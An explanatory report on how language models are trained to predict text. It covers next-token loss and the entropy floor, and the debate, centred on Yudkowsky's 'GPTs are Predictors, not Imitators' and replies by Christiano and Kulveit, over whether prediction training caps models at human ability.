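# Why predicting human text requires more than imitating the humans who wrote it

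## How language models are trained to predict text

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all began this way. Their developers collected an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and adjusted each network's numbers until it gave high probability to the words that actually followed. People who study these systems disagree about how far this training can go. Some expect it to produce, at best, a good copy of the people who wrote the text. Others think predicting what a person wrote can require abilities the writer never needed, so the training has no natural stopping point at the human level. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the training measures.

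### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word such as "the" is usually a single token, a rare word is split into several, and the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens in all (Andrej Karpathy, *microgpt*, 2026).

The network computes a score, which can be any number, for every token in that vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), works through an example of predicting the word after "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

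Training scores those probabilities with the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0.15 bits if the model gave that token a probability of 90%, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. In the textbook's example, the next token is "all", so the loss is about 1.2 bits. The other tokens matter only because the probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability given to a wrong token is unavailable to the right one. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or well written, or for whether a reasonable person could have predicted the next token.

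A model that predicts a text better can also compress it better. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses coding theory to describe the loss, averaged over a text, as the expected number of bits needed to store the text with a code built from the model's probabilities.

### The entropy floor

No predictor can reach zero average loss on ordinary text, because several continuations are usually possible. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the example "The food was". Suppose that "delicious" follows half the time, and "expensive" and "bland" a quarter of the time each. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.5 bits. A model that gives each word a third does slightly worse, at 1.58 bits. A model that gives "delicious" 90% and the others 5% each does much worse, at 2.24 bits, even though it correctly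 ranks "delicious" as the most likely word.

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token given the text so far, and q for the model's. Then

$$-\sum p \log q \;=\; -\sum p \log p \;+\; \sum p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

The left side is the model's average loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which no model can change. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. So the best possible predictor assigns the true probabilities, and its loss equals the entropy. The entropy measures what cannot be predicted from the text so far, not how clever the writer was.

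Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, call the divergence "excess entropy" and argue that a model's misunderstandings show up in it. They illustrate this with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Anyone who knows about councils and demonstrations knows that the councilmen feared violence, so for a human reader the answer has zero entropy. Language models from around 2016 gave the two groups about equal probability, so their loss on the question of who feared violence would be about one bit, all of it excess entropy.

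This also explains how a small drop in average loss can go with a large change in ability. Arora and Goyal start from a formula that other researchers fitted to the Chinchilla family of models:

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the loss is in natural-logarithm units of about 1.44 bits each. For a hundred billion adjustable numbers and a trillion tokens, the two shrinking terms add up to about 0.25, compared with 1.61 for the constant. Making N and D ten times larger lowers the total loss by only 7% but halves the part above the constant. Treating the 1.61 as the entropy of the text assumes that ever larger networks with ever more data would eventually learn the true probabilities perfectly. The constant also depends on how the developers cut text into tokens.

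No one yet knows exactly where the floor lies. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated it by having people guess English text letter by letter. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, give his estimate as 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter. Modern models have losses in the same range. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among a collection of models, about 0.71 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one English character), to approximate the entropy of its test text. But a model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so a better predictor might achieve a lower loss.

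In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss of four models changes as they receive more of the preceding text. On ordinary web pages, the loss kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, the longest stretch tested, and the models predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty. On poems, the loss did seem to level off. Lufkin and colleagues find the same kind of useful information at every distance they measured in long documents, and they point out that a model can lower its loss only by exploiting such structure. The lowest achievable average loss is therefore lower for a page of text than for a sentence, and nobody knows how far above it today's models are.

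Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) give figures for models of different sizes on a large public text collection. A small model with 125 million adjustable numbers had a perplexity of about 29, and one with 6 billion had a perplexity of about 12, with wide margins of error on both. The smaller model's top guess was correct for 48% of tokens, and the larger model's for only 58%. Top-guess accuracy leaves out most of what the loss measures, which is how well the model spreads its probability when it is unsure.

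### How training changes the network

The adjustable numbers, or parameters, start out random. Developers feed in a piece of text, compute the average loss, and use calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. They then move every parameter a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with the next piece of text. This procedure is called gradient descent. The training needs no human labels because the text already contains the right answer at every position.

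Karpathy's toy model is small enough that one can follow the whole training process. It has 4,192 parameters and learns from 32,000 first names, using 27 tokens: the letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start and end of a name. Its loss starts at about 3.3 in natural-logarithm units, the same as assigning equal probability to all 27 tokens. After 1,000 steps the loss is around 2.37, a perplexity of about 11. The lowest loss the formula allows is zero, as Karpathy notes, but no amount of training can reach it on this task because real names that begin with the same letters continue in different ways.

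Gradient descent improves the network step by step from its current state, with no guarantee of reaching the lowest possible loss. The network also learns some things faster than others. When Scheibner and colleagues tracked one of their own models during training, its short-range loss leveled off quickly, while its use of distant text improved much more slowly.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to output probabilities. The text goes through a series of layers, more than a hundred in some large models, and each layer combines information from earlier tokens and transforms the result. The number of layers is the same whether the next token is the second half of a common word or the answer to a long sum. During training, the model always predicts the next token from the text the human wrote. Giving the correct token a low probability increases the loss but doesn't change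 the context for the next prediction.

### From predictor to writer

To generate text, a program samples from the model: it picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again to pick the next one. Most systems adjust sampling with a setting called temperature. The program divides all the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin show the effect on their four-word example.

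| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 32% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| 10 | 27% | 26% | 24% | 23% |

Every row uses the same network. At temperature 1, the program draws from the probabilities the model learned. At temperatures near zero, it picks the most likely token almost every time, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text.

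A model that has only had this training is a base model. Karpathy calls it "a document completer, not a chatbot". In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small base model from 2019. It treated the words as the middle of a sentence and continued with an invented politician who resigned amid criticism. GPT-2 is a weak predictor. A stronger base model can answer questions if the prompt looks like a document in which answers follow, such as a quiz, but it is still completing the document.

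The assistants people use in 2026 have all gone through post-training as well. Developers first continue training with the same loss on curated conversations and instructions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training rewards those that human judges or an automatic check score highly. Piper concludes that such assistants are no longer simply next-token predictors. One of her readers objected that every language model is one at every stage. The reader is right about the mechanism, since a finished assistant still produces one token at a time from a set of probabilities. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities no longer estimate what a human author would have written next. Claims about what predicting human text can teach therefore apply most clearly to base models, which researchers can still obtain. Lufkin and colleagues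 used four of them.

### The task, the network and the text

The claim that language models are "just predicting the next word" can describe the training task, the trained network, or the text the network produces. It can easily be true of one without being true of the others.

The prediction task consists of a scoring rule and a body of text. Its properties, including the lowest possible loss, don't depend on how well any network performs.

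Gradient descent sets the network's parameters, and we can't tell from the scoring rule alone what arrangement it found. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), with an example from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents the position in the line along a spiral-like curve in six dimensions and compares lengths by rotating such curves.

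The text a model generates depends on the network, the prompt, the temperature and the model's own earlier output. A low loss on human text does not guarantee good long passages, because a model generating text has to build on its own words, including its mistakes, which it never had to do when it was trained to predict human text. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, used this to argue against the whole approach. Finished assistants have done better than his argument predicted. Piper, for example, describes Claude modifying a video game for her, reading the error message after a crash and fixing the fault. Generating text is still different from predicting it, and much of post-training addresses the difference.

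In this report, a predictor is a system judged by the probability it gives to the actual next token, while an imitator is judged by whether its output could pass for human writing. If the text is a stranger's diary, an imitator can write any plausible entry, but a predictor scores well only if it gave high probability to the entry the stranger actually wrote. The two terms are easy to confuse because a perfect predictor, sampled at temperature 1, would also be a perfect imitator. Its output would follow the same probabilities as human text, so no test could tell them apart. But a good imitator can be a poor predictor, because a system can write plausible diary entries without being able to guess what this particular stranger did on a given day.

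Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. It was written to refute the common view that human abilities set a ceiling on models trained to predict human text. On that view, the model is an imitator and needs, at most, the abilities of the people it imitates. Since people wrote every passage in the training text, it is hard to see why training would build a skill that none of them had. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) also rejects this view, though its writer admits to having been confused about it for a long time.

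## The argument that predicting text is harder than writing it

The argument against a human ceiling starts from the difference between writing text and predicting it. A writer only has to produce some words, but a predictor has to give high probability to those particular words before seeing them, often without something the writer had, such as a lab result or time to revise.

### How the argument developed

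Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave an early version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's GPT-3. Branwen's "pretraining thesis" is that human writing relies on logic, causation and history, mostly without stating them, so a model can reach the lowest loss only by learning them. The essay describes the order in which this learning might happen and gives rough losses in bits per character.

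| What the model has learned | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 |
| How common letters and spaces are | 5 |
| Which words exist, and basic punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to start making sense | 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| For comparison: people doing the same task | 0.7 |

The later improvements barely change the average loss. One of Branwen's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, though no human reader would miss the mistake. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago adds far less to the average. Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning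 that the loss remaining at that stage consists largely of errors that take reasoning to remove.

Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that models were already better than people at next-token prediction. Those models still failed at plenty of reasoning that people find easy. Ward A, commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, explains how both can be true. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", a person cares whether the model knows the country, but the loss gives "rainy" just as much weight. A model can therefore be better than people on average while still being worse on the few tokens that take thought. Branwen's suggestion that a model with a human-level loss would have to understand everything a human does now looks too strong. But the loss can keep falling below the human level.

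Branwen was never fully convinced by the thesis alone, and compared it to a magic trick. Computer scientists know of algorithms that are intelligent in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Text prediction might have been equally impractical. It might have required more text than exists, or the networks might have kept absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's results did more than the logic to change Branwen's mind.

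*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* (Cleo Nardo, 2022) responds to a party guest who suggested that it is. As Nardo reconstructs the guest's argument, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't on the internet, and a model doesn't need to know it to predict the internet. The same applies to proofs of theorems that no mathematician can prove. In reply, Nardo suggests it is better to imagine that the whole universe wrote the internet and that "humans are just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". What people write depends on everything they interact with, so Nardo argues that a perfect model of the text would have to cover those things too.

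Nardo's example is chess. Suppose the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human. Even if a person typed the moves, a model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict them better than one that couldn't. Nardo would count a model as having learned to play at that level if part of its network works as a chess engine, or if someone could build a short, fast engine that feeds the model the opening moves of "a game between two Stockfish engines" and plays whatever it predicts. Nardo argues only that "humans wrote all the text" is no reason to think a network can't learn this, not that any network will.

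Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. For text by people, that includes their thoughts, feelings and ideas. He added that a model that had learned all this could be asked how a person of exceptional insight would act, and might extrapolate to a decent answer even if no such person existed. This second claim needs more support than the first, because training scores a model's predictions of text by real writers, and there is no text by the imagined person against which to check the extrapolation.

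Yudkowsky published *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on 8 April 2023. He borrowed Sutskever's image of text as a shadow of the processes that caused it, and added examples in which predicting text is harder than writing it. A commenter called BabyBeluga reported conversations with skilled Google engineers who thought that even enormous networks could not exceed human-level intelligence because the internet is human-level. Yudkowsky's example about hashes was enough to change their minds.

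In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They replaced the hashes with a hospital report, a less conclusive but more realistic example.

### Text that is easy to write and hard to compute

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the two primes. Someone writing the list might pick 83 and 97, multiply them, and write "8051, 83, 97". A predictor that has read only "8051" has to factor it to predict what comes next. Once it has seen 83, a single division gives 97, so nearly all the difficulty is in predicting the first prime. With primes of hundreds of digits, the writer still does only one multiplication, but factoring the product may be beyond any existing computer. Yudkowsky says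 GPT models won't manage this for large primes, but he uses the example to show that a predictor may need to be more capable than whatever generated the text.

Such text exists. Another commenter on the post observed that web pages explaining RSA, an encryption system that relies on the difficulty of factoring, often include sample keys. The commenter raised this as an objection, since it shows how unrealistic a perfect predictor is.

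The hash example has the same structure, and it is easy to put numbers on it. A hash function turns a piece of data into a short code. Anyone can run it forwards, but its designers intend that nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the data. Suppose a writer picks eight lowercase letters at random, computes their hash with a standard function that gives 64 digits in base 16, and writes down the hash followed by the letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible strings of letters. A model that can't invert the hash can do no better than treat them all as equally likely, so its loss on the letters is

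$$\log_2 26^8 = 8 \times 4.70 \approx 37.6 \text{ bits}$$

A model that can invert the hash has a loss of almost zero on the letters. The writer never inverted anything.

Including the loss on the hash itself shows where the difficulty comes from. A model that sees no pattern in the 64 digits loses 4 bits on each, or 256 in all. A model that could search through every string would lose far fewer. It couldn't predict the first nine or ten digits, but after those, usually only one string of letters would fit, and it could compute the remaining digits from that string.

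| Order of the text | What the model can do | Loss on hash | Loss on letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash first | Neither compute nor invert the hash | 256 | 37.6 | 293.6 |
| Hash first | Search all the strings | 37.6 | about 0 | 37.6 |
| Letters first | Not compute the hash | 256 | 37.6 | 293.6 |
| Letters first | Compute the hash | about 0 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

The lowest possible total is the same in both orders, because the only real randomness is in the writer's choice of letters. But a predictor may need billions of forward calculations if the hash comes first, rather than the single one the writer did, which is enough if the letters come first.

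Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, argued more generally that if a text set out each step of a process in order, a predictor could do as well as possible by running the same process, and would need no greater ability than the original had. But texts often give the outcome before the details that led to it. Predicting a text is therefore harder than writing it only when the text hides or postpones something the writer used, and much ordinary text does neither.

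Yudkowsky contrasts this with the task of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces samples and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Even if the discriminator can compute hashes, the first network can fool it by choosing some letters, hashing them, and presenting the pair. An imitator like this only has to produce a realistic pair, which it can do without inverting a hash, whereas a predictor has to predict a particular pair that someone else chose.

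An imitator can privately choose the letters before writing the hash, but one reader, commenting on another copy of the post, points out that training discourages a language model from doing this. The hash in the training text is the human writer's, so a model that put its probability on a hash of its own choosing would be wrong almost every time. It gets a lower loss by spreading its probability evenly over the possible digits. A model trained to predict in this way therefore fails to imitate the writer when it generates text, producing a meaningless hash followed by unrelated letters.

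The contrast with GANs depends on who chooses the first half of the text, though. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, noted that a GAN can also be given some text and required to complete it convincingly. He considers that task harder than next-token prediction. The hash case shows why it wouldn't be easier. An imitator can easily write a realistic pair when it is free to make up both halves, but if someone else supplies the hash, the discriminator will reject any letters that don't match, so the imitator has to invert the hash, as a predictor does.

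### Text that reports what happened

In the prime and hash examples, the text already contains everything needed to work out the answer. Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about a particular day. Their writers recorded what they observed, but the predictor has to guess without looking. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* says that if people could predict results sections, they wouldn't have needed to run the experiments. This is true of the experiment but somewhat overstates how hard the text is to predict. A paper's abstract usually gives the main finding before the results section begins, so the hard tokens are the ones that report details not revealed earlier.

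The medical report used by Yudkowsky and Soares is a cleaner case. On the third day of a hospital stay, a patient becomes confused and develops tremors. The report goes on to say that the ammonia level in the patient's blood was "found to be", and the model has to predict the next word. It gives "elevated" 70%, "normal" 20%, and other words the remaining 10%. The report says "normal". The loss is

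$$-\log_2 0.2 \approx 2.32 \text{ bits}$$

If the word had been "elevated", the loss would have been 0.51 bits. Over many reports, training favors whatever in the network tracks how patients do, whereas the doctor who wrote the sentence only had to read a number off a lab sheet.

An imitator could have written "elevated" here, and the report would have read perfectly well. The model even estimated that finding to be the more typical one. Suppose a second model uses something earlier in the record, perhaps a drug that can cause the same symptoms, and gives "normal" 60%. Its loss is 0.74 bits, which is 1.58 bits lower than the first model's. That difference comes entirely from medical knowledge, since both words are equally good English.

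But one report can't show that the first model was wrong. If a fifth of patients with exactly this record have normal ammonia, then 20% was the best possible estimate, and the 2.32 bits were bad luck. Distinguishing a poor model from bad luck requires averaging over many such patients. The example still shows how learning more medicine than the writer used could improve a model's predictions, up to the limit of what can be inferred from the record. How that limit compares with the performance of good doctors is an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI now beats most doctors at certain diagnoses, but that alone doesn't show how much of the skill came from predicting reports.

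AGI Friday takes the example further, with an idea it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. In this version, doctors are writing up patients with a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors record this, along with the histories of other patients. To predict what happens to the next patient, a model has to find the pattern in the disease, which it can't copy from the doctors because they don't know it. A weak model could rely on "cough" and "fever" often appearing together. The stronger the model, the more its predictions would have to depend on something like a theory of the disease.

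The new disease may be the most useful of these examples. The hash shows that prediction can demand superhuman ability, but few people would expect a network to acquire that particular ability. The disease example requires only that many records contain more information than their authors noticed, and even a partial theory of the disease lowers the loss.

### Text that depends on who wrote it

Some of what a model must predict comes from the writer, including the writer's mistakes. Yudkowsky stresses that models are trained to predict human error, which isn't the same as being error-prone. He compares a good predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them on stage, guessing which mistakes they would make and making them on purpose. Her performance is little evidence of how often she makes mistakes herself. Similarly, errors in a base model's output don't show how capable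 the network is, because they may be accurate predictions of what an error-prone writer would write.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that predicting errors often takes less skill than this suggests. He divides errors into systematic and random. A schoolchild who forgets to carry and writes that 47 plus 38 is 75 has made a systematic error. The easiest way to predict that answer is to run the child's faulty procedure, which takes no more skill than the child has. If the error is random, such as a slip of the hand, knowing the child better may not help at all. But the predictor first has to work out from earlier answers whether the child carries, because a class's worksheets come from both children who carry and children who don't. Yudkowsky thinks this inference is the hard part.

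Yudkowsky makes the same point with an extreme case. Someone asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" without effort. Now imagine a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read everything you ever posted online, and gives "mongo" a 20% probability. Its loss on the word is 2.32 bits. Guessing five letters at random would give a loss of 23.5 bits, so this mind has extracted about 21 bits of information about you. It could play you convincingly, and nobody would conclude that it was only as smart as you. Yudkowsky says that GPT models are nowhere near this capable.

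Kulveit objects that nothing physically realistic comes close to this either. A mind that could do it belongs, he says, in "the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods", and a system with limited computing power would be foolish to spend much of it on strings that people introduce as random. Yudkowsky also leaves open whether a person's posts and three nonsense words contain enough information to justify 20%. If they don't, no amount of intelligence could reach that figure. The example shows that the loss would keep improving if a model could do this, but it gives no reason to think that anything can.

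The last example is about time. People spend hours or days on much of what they publish, and the finished text rarely includes the drafts. A model has to predict each token with a fixed amount of computation, which Yudkowsky estimates at around 200 sequential steps for GPT-4, though he says he doesn't know the number of layers. He says a person can write a rap battle in an hour, while the model has to predict it on the fly. Several readers pointed out that rappers improvise, so a better example would be a line of poetry that the poet rewrote ten times to set up a later rhyme. This difficulty differs from the others because the model doesn't need any knowledge the writer lacked, but has to reach the same result faster.

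### The premises and the two conclusions

Yudkowsky presents his case as a series of examples, without numbered steps. A reconstruction might run as follows.

1. The next-token loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that actually came next.
2. In some texts, that token depends on a hidden cause, meaning a fact or process that shaped the text but that the text so far doesn't state.
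3. For some of these texts, a predictor could infer more about the hidden cause than the writer knew or had to work out, and in some cases more than any human could.
4. So a model with exactly human abilities would still have loss left to remove.
5. Therefore the task sets no human ceiling on what a model can learn.

This modest conclusion needs only one kind of text that satisfies the third premise, and the hash example is hard to dispute. The task still has an entropy floor, and the argument doesn't establish that training will find these superhuman abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that they don't know whether language models will learn enough to automate science, only that training on human text is no fundamental barrier.

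Proponents of this argument find some encouragement in board games. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the human world champion at Go in 2016, had learned from human games and from playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and overtook the best players within three days. The proponents take this to show that gradient descent strengthens whatever works, whether or not a human thought of it first. That is a fair point about gradient descent, but it is weaker evidence about predicting text, because AlphaGo Zero learned from winning and losing and was never rewarded for matching a human's move.

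Yudkowsky's second conclusion is that trained models probably don't think like people. It depends on the further premises that the prediction task differs from the task that shaped human minds, that gradient descent differs from natural selection, and that different problems tackled in different ways usually have different solutions. In his example of a flint handaxe, someone can predict how the flint will chip because they know about flint, not because they first became able to act like any handaxe and then picked the right one. Similarly, he thinks predicting a person isn't mostly a matter of being able to be anyone and then choosing whom to be.

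A network could surpass people by doing recognizably human reasoning faster and with more knowledge, and another could work in a wholly alien way yet fall well short of people. Christiano accepts that, in the limit of very strong prediction, a model would both surpass people and think unlike them. But he asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. One could compare its direct forecast of a news story with the forecast it reaches by predicting a person who reasons through the story step by step. If the second is better, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing human steps. Christiano expects AI to transform the world well before the limit, so he doesn't think the loss function is enough to determine how the model does its most useful thinking.

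### Is the task "harder than being an actual human"?

Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are trained on a task harder than being an actual human. This sentence caused most of the argument in the comments, even among people who agreed that there was no ceiling.

Kulveit thought this argument was plainly wrong. On a common view in neuroscience, part of the brain's work is to predict its own sensory input and adjust itself when the prediction fails. Human ability doesn't limit how well that task could be done either. Perfectly predicting what will hit your retina would require understanding everything that can affect what you see. For example, a friend of his had analyzed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant learning to predict the combined output of a vast number of particle collisions. Perfect prediction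 of text and perfect prediction of sensory input are both unlimited tasks, and neither is harder. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit (2023) went on to analyze language models in terms of active inference, a theory that minds reduce prediction error both by updating their beliefs and by acting on the world.

Kulveit's deeper complaint was that the comparison mixes two kinds of thing. "Predict the internet" is a task with no stated standard of success, while "being an actual human" is a level of performance that humans reach by definition. Setting a standard for each task fixes this. Predicting text almost perfectly is then, unsurprisingly, harder than predicting one's senses well enough to live a normal life. Predicting text only as well as GPT-4 did is a closer match, and neither task is then clearly harder, since people can't predict text that well and GPT-4 couldn't do the human task. Kulveit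 added that failing at a task someone else can do isn't a sign of lesser intelligence in general, giving the example that his phone can remember a random 50,000-digit number and he can't.

The human task in this comparison can also be defined in more than one way. Natural selection shaped brains for survival and reproduction, and Christiano guesses that near-perfect reproductive success would be harder to achieve than a near-perfect loss on text. But people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though his brain evolved to promote reproduction. Whichever human task we choose, comparing its difficulty with that of next-token prediction does little to explain how either humans or language models think.

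Yudkowsky replied that Kulveit had read him too broadly, and that he had meant that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He agreed that predicting text perfectly is not harder in principle than perfectly doing the tasks humans evolved to solve, and said he hadn't claimed it was. Another commenter took the narrower claim to be that GPT's task is harder than being human as well as humans manage it, which is also true of playing chess or calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this.

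On that reading the sentence is correct, and Kulveit never disputed the point behind it. He said the cap on ability was a mistake and recommended Nardo's post as a sounder argument against it. But the narrower reading can't support the second conclusion in the way the original paragraph seems to. Yudkowsky writes that because the task is "different from and harder than" being human, it would be surprising if GPTs thought like humans. The difference between the tasks could be a reason for that, but it is hard to see what the extra difficulty adds, since people also face problems with no upper limit and still think like people.

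We can infer little about a system from the difficulty of the task it attempts, as two examples from the discussion show. In one exchange, Kulveit offered a reader a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science, and then asked whether the reader felt any smarter. Christiano's example is a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player who chooses at random still wins a third of the time. If a trained system does no better, we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play.

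## The reply that imitation does most of the work

Christiano replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, within the hour, and Kulveit did so the next day. Both shifted the discussion from how difficult the task is to what a real network, whose predictions are far from perfect, would learn. Other researchers have since given their own reasons for thinking that most of what language models can do comes from copying people.

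### What a limited network can afford

Kulveit describes any real predictor's problem as one of cognitive economy. A network has a fixed number of parameters and a fixed amount of computation in each forward pass, so whatever it learns uses capacity that could have gone to something else. Training tends to favor whatever lowers the average loss most for the capacity it needs. People have limited capacity too. Kulveit notes that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we learn very little about them from the fact that the task is impossible.

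A rough sum shows how little some abilities are worth. In the hash example, a model that can't invert the hash loses 37.6 bits on the eight random letters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one token in a billion begins an answer like this. Learning to invert the hash would then save

$$\frac{37.6}{10^9} \approx 0.00000004 \text{ bits per token}$$

Over a trillion tokens of training text, predicting the hashes could save 37,600 bits in total. A slightly better grasp of ordinary English that saved 0.01 bits per token would add up to ten billion bits, about 270,000 times as much.

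The loss formula for the Chinchilla models lets us put a rough price on capacity. In that formula, one more parameter lowers the loss of a network with N parameters by about

$$\frac{0.34 \times 406.4}{N^{1.34}} \times 1.44 \text{ bits per token}$$

For a hundred billion parameters, this comes to 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ bits. An ability that saves 0.00000004 bits per token is therefore worth having only if it takes up fewer than about 100,000 parameters, a millionth of the network. This assumes that gradient descent finds the best use for every parameter, which is not guaranteed. The network couldn't invert a good hash anyway, because searching through the possible strings takes far more computation than a forward pass performs. But the same limit on parameters applies to any ability that saves as few bits per token.

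The same reasoning underlies Kulveit's view that re-enacting a systematic error is the easiest way for a model to predict it. A network that can already add needs almost no extra capacity to leave out the carry, as the schoolchild does.

A model with limited capacity does better to learn the rate of random errors than to try to predict each one. Suppose a typist hits a wrong key once in every thousand characters, and all 25 other letters are equally likely. A model that knows only these rates loses about 0.016 bits per character because of the slips. Predicting every slip would save all of that, a respectable gain, but the model would have to know how the typist's fingers were moving and what the typist was paying attention to. The text contains almost no information about either.

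Kulveit thinks a network's limits could push it either toward thinking as people do or toward predicting people in a highly inhuman way. He calls GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it has to model the writing of all of humanity, a job that doesn't suit a single human mind. He compares it to Amazon's recommendation system, which no person could match across a hundred million customers, though a person who studied one customer closely would probably do better for that customer. Kulveit expected that GPT-4 got its cleverer methods partly by developing them itself, because they helped with prediction, and partly from text in which people were using them.

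### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano's question concerns the same two possibilities. If a news story begins "The central bank met on Thursday and", a model can forecast the next words directly, using whatever it knows about banks and news. Alternatively, someone can give it the opening of an economist's notes on the coming decision, let it write out the economist's thoughts about inflation and jobs, and read the forecast at the end.

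In the direct forecast, any thinking the model does goes into predicting the text. When it writes the notes, much of the thinking is in the predicted text itself. The model produces the step an economist would take next, then the one after that. If the economist's method is sound, the steps lead to a correct conclusion for the same reason they would if the economist had taken them.

When Christiano compares the two forecasts, he counts better results from the written reasoning as evidence of imitation. He expected each method to have strengths. The direct forecast can use a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. But he thought that for most economically valuable work, the most useful approach was to have models imitate the steps people take.

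Each token the model writes gives it another forward pass, so written reasoning could improve the forecast simply by giving the model more computation. Christiano thinks that for a nearly perfect predictor, this extra computation would be the only benefit of following human steps, and a tiny one. For a weaker model, a useful control would be to have it write the same number of filler tokens before its forecast. If the filler didn't help, any improvement from written reasoning would be due to its content.

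Copying human steps doesn't require pretending to be a particular human. A child can learn long division from a teacher without pretending to be the teacher. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a GPT model probably doesn't work by figuring out whom to simulate and then simulating them, but he thought this wasn't much evidence about where the model's ability came from.

His game of encrypted rock paper scissors was a reply to the commenter antimonyanthony, who had asked why the difficulty of a task shouldn't matter for a model that is still far from the limit. The encrypted message determines the opponent's move, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A predictor that can't break the encryption has a loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Its loss will probably stay there however long it trains, because gradient descent works by following small improvements, and partly understanding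 the encryption scheme doesn't improve the predictor's guesses.

Christiano had also compared the levels of performance that GPT-4 and people actually reach. He guessed that getting a loss as low as GPT-4's was probably much easier than doing the human task as well as people do.

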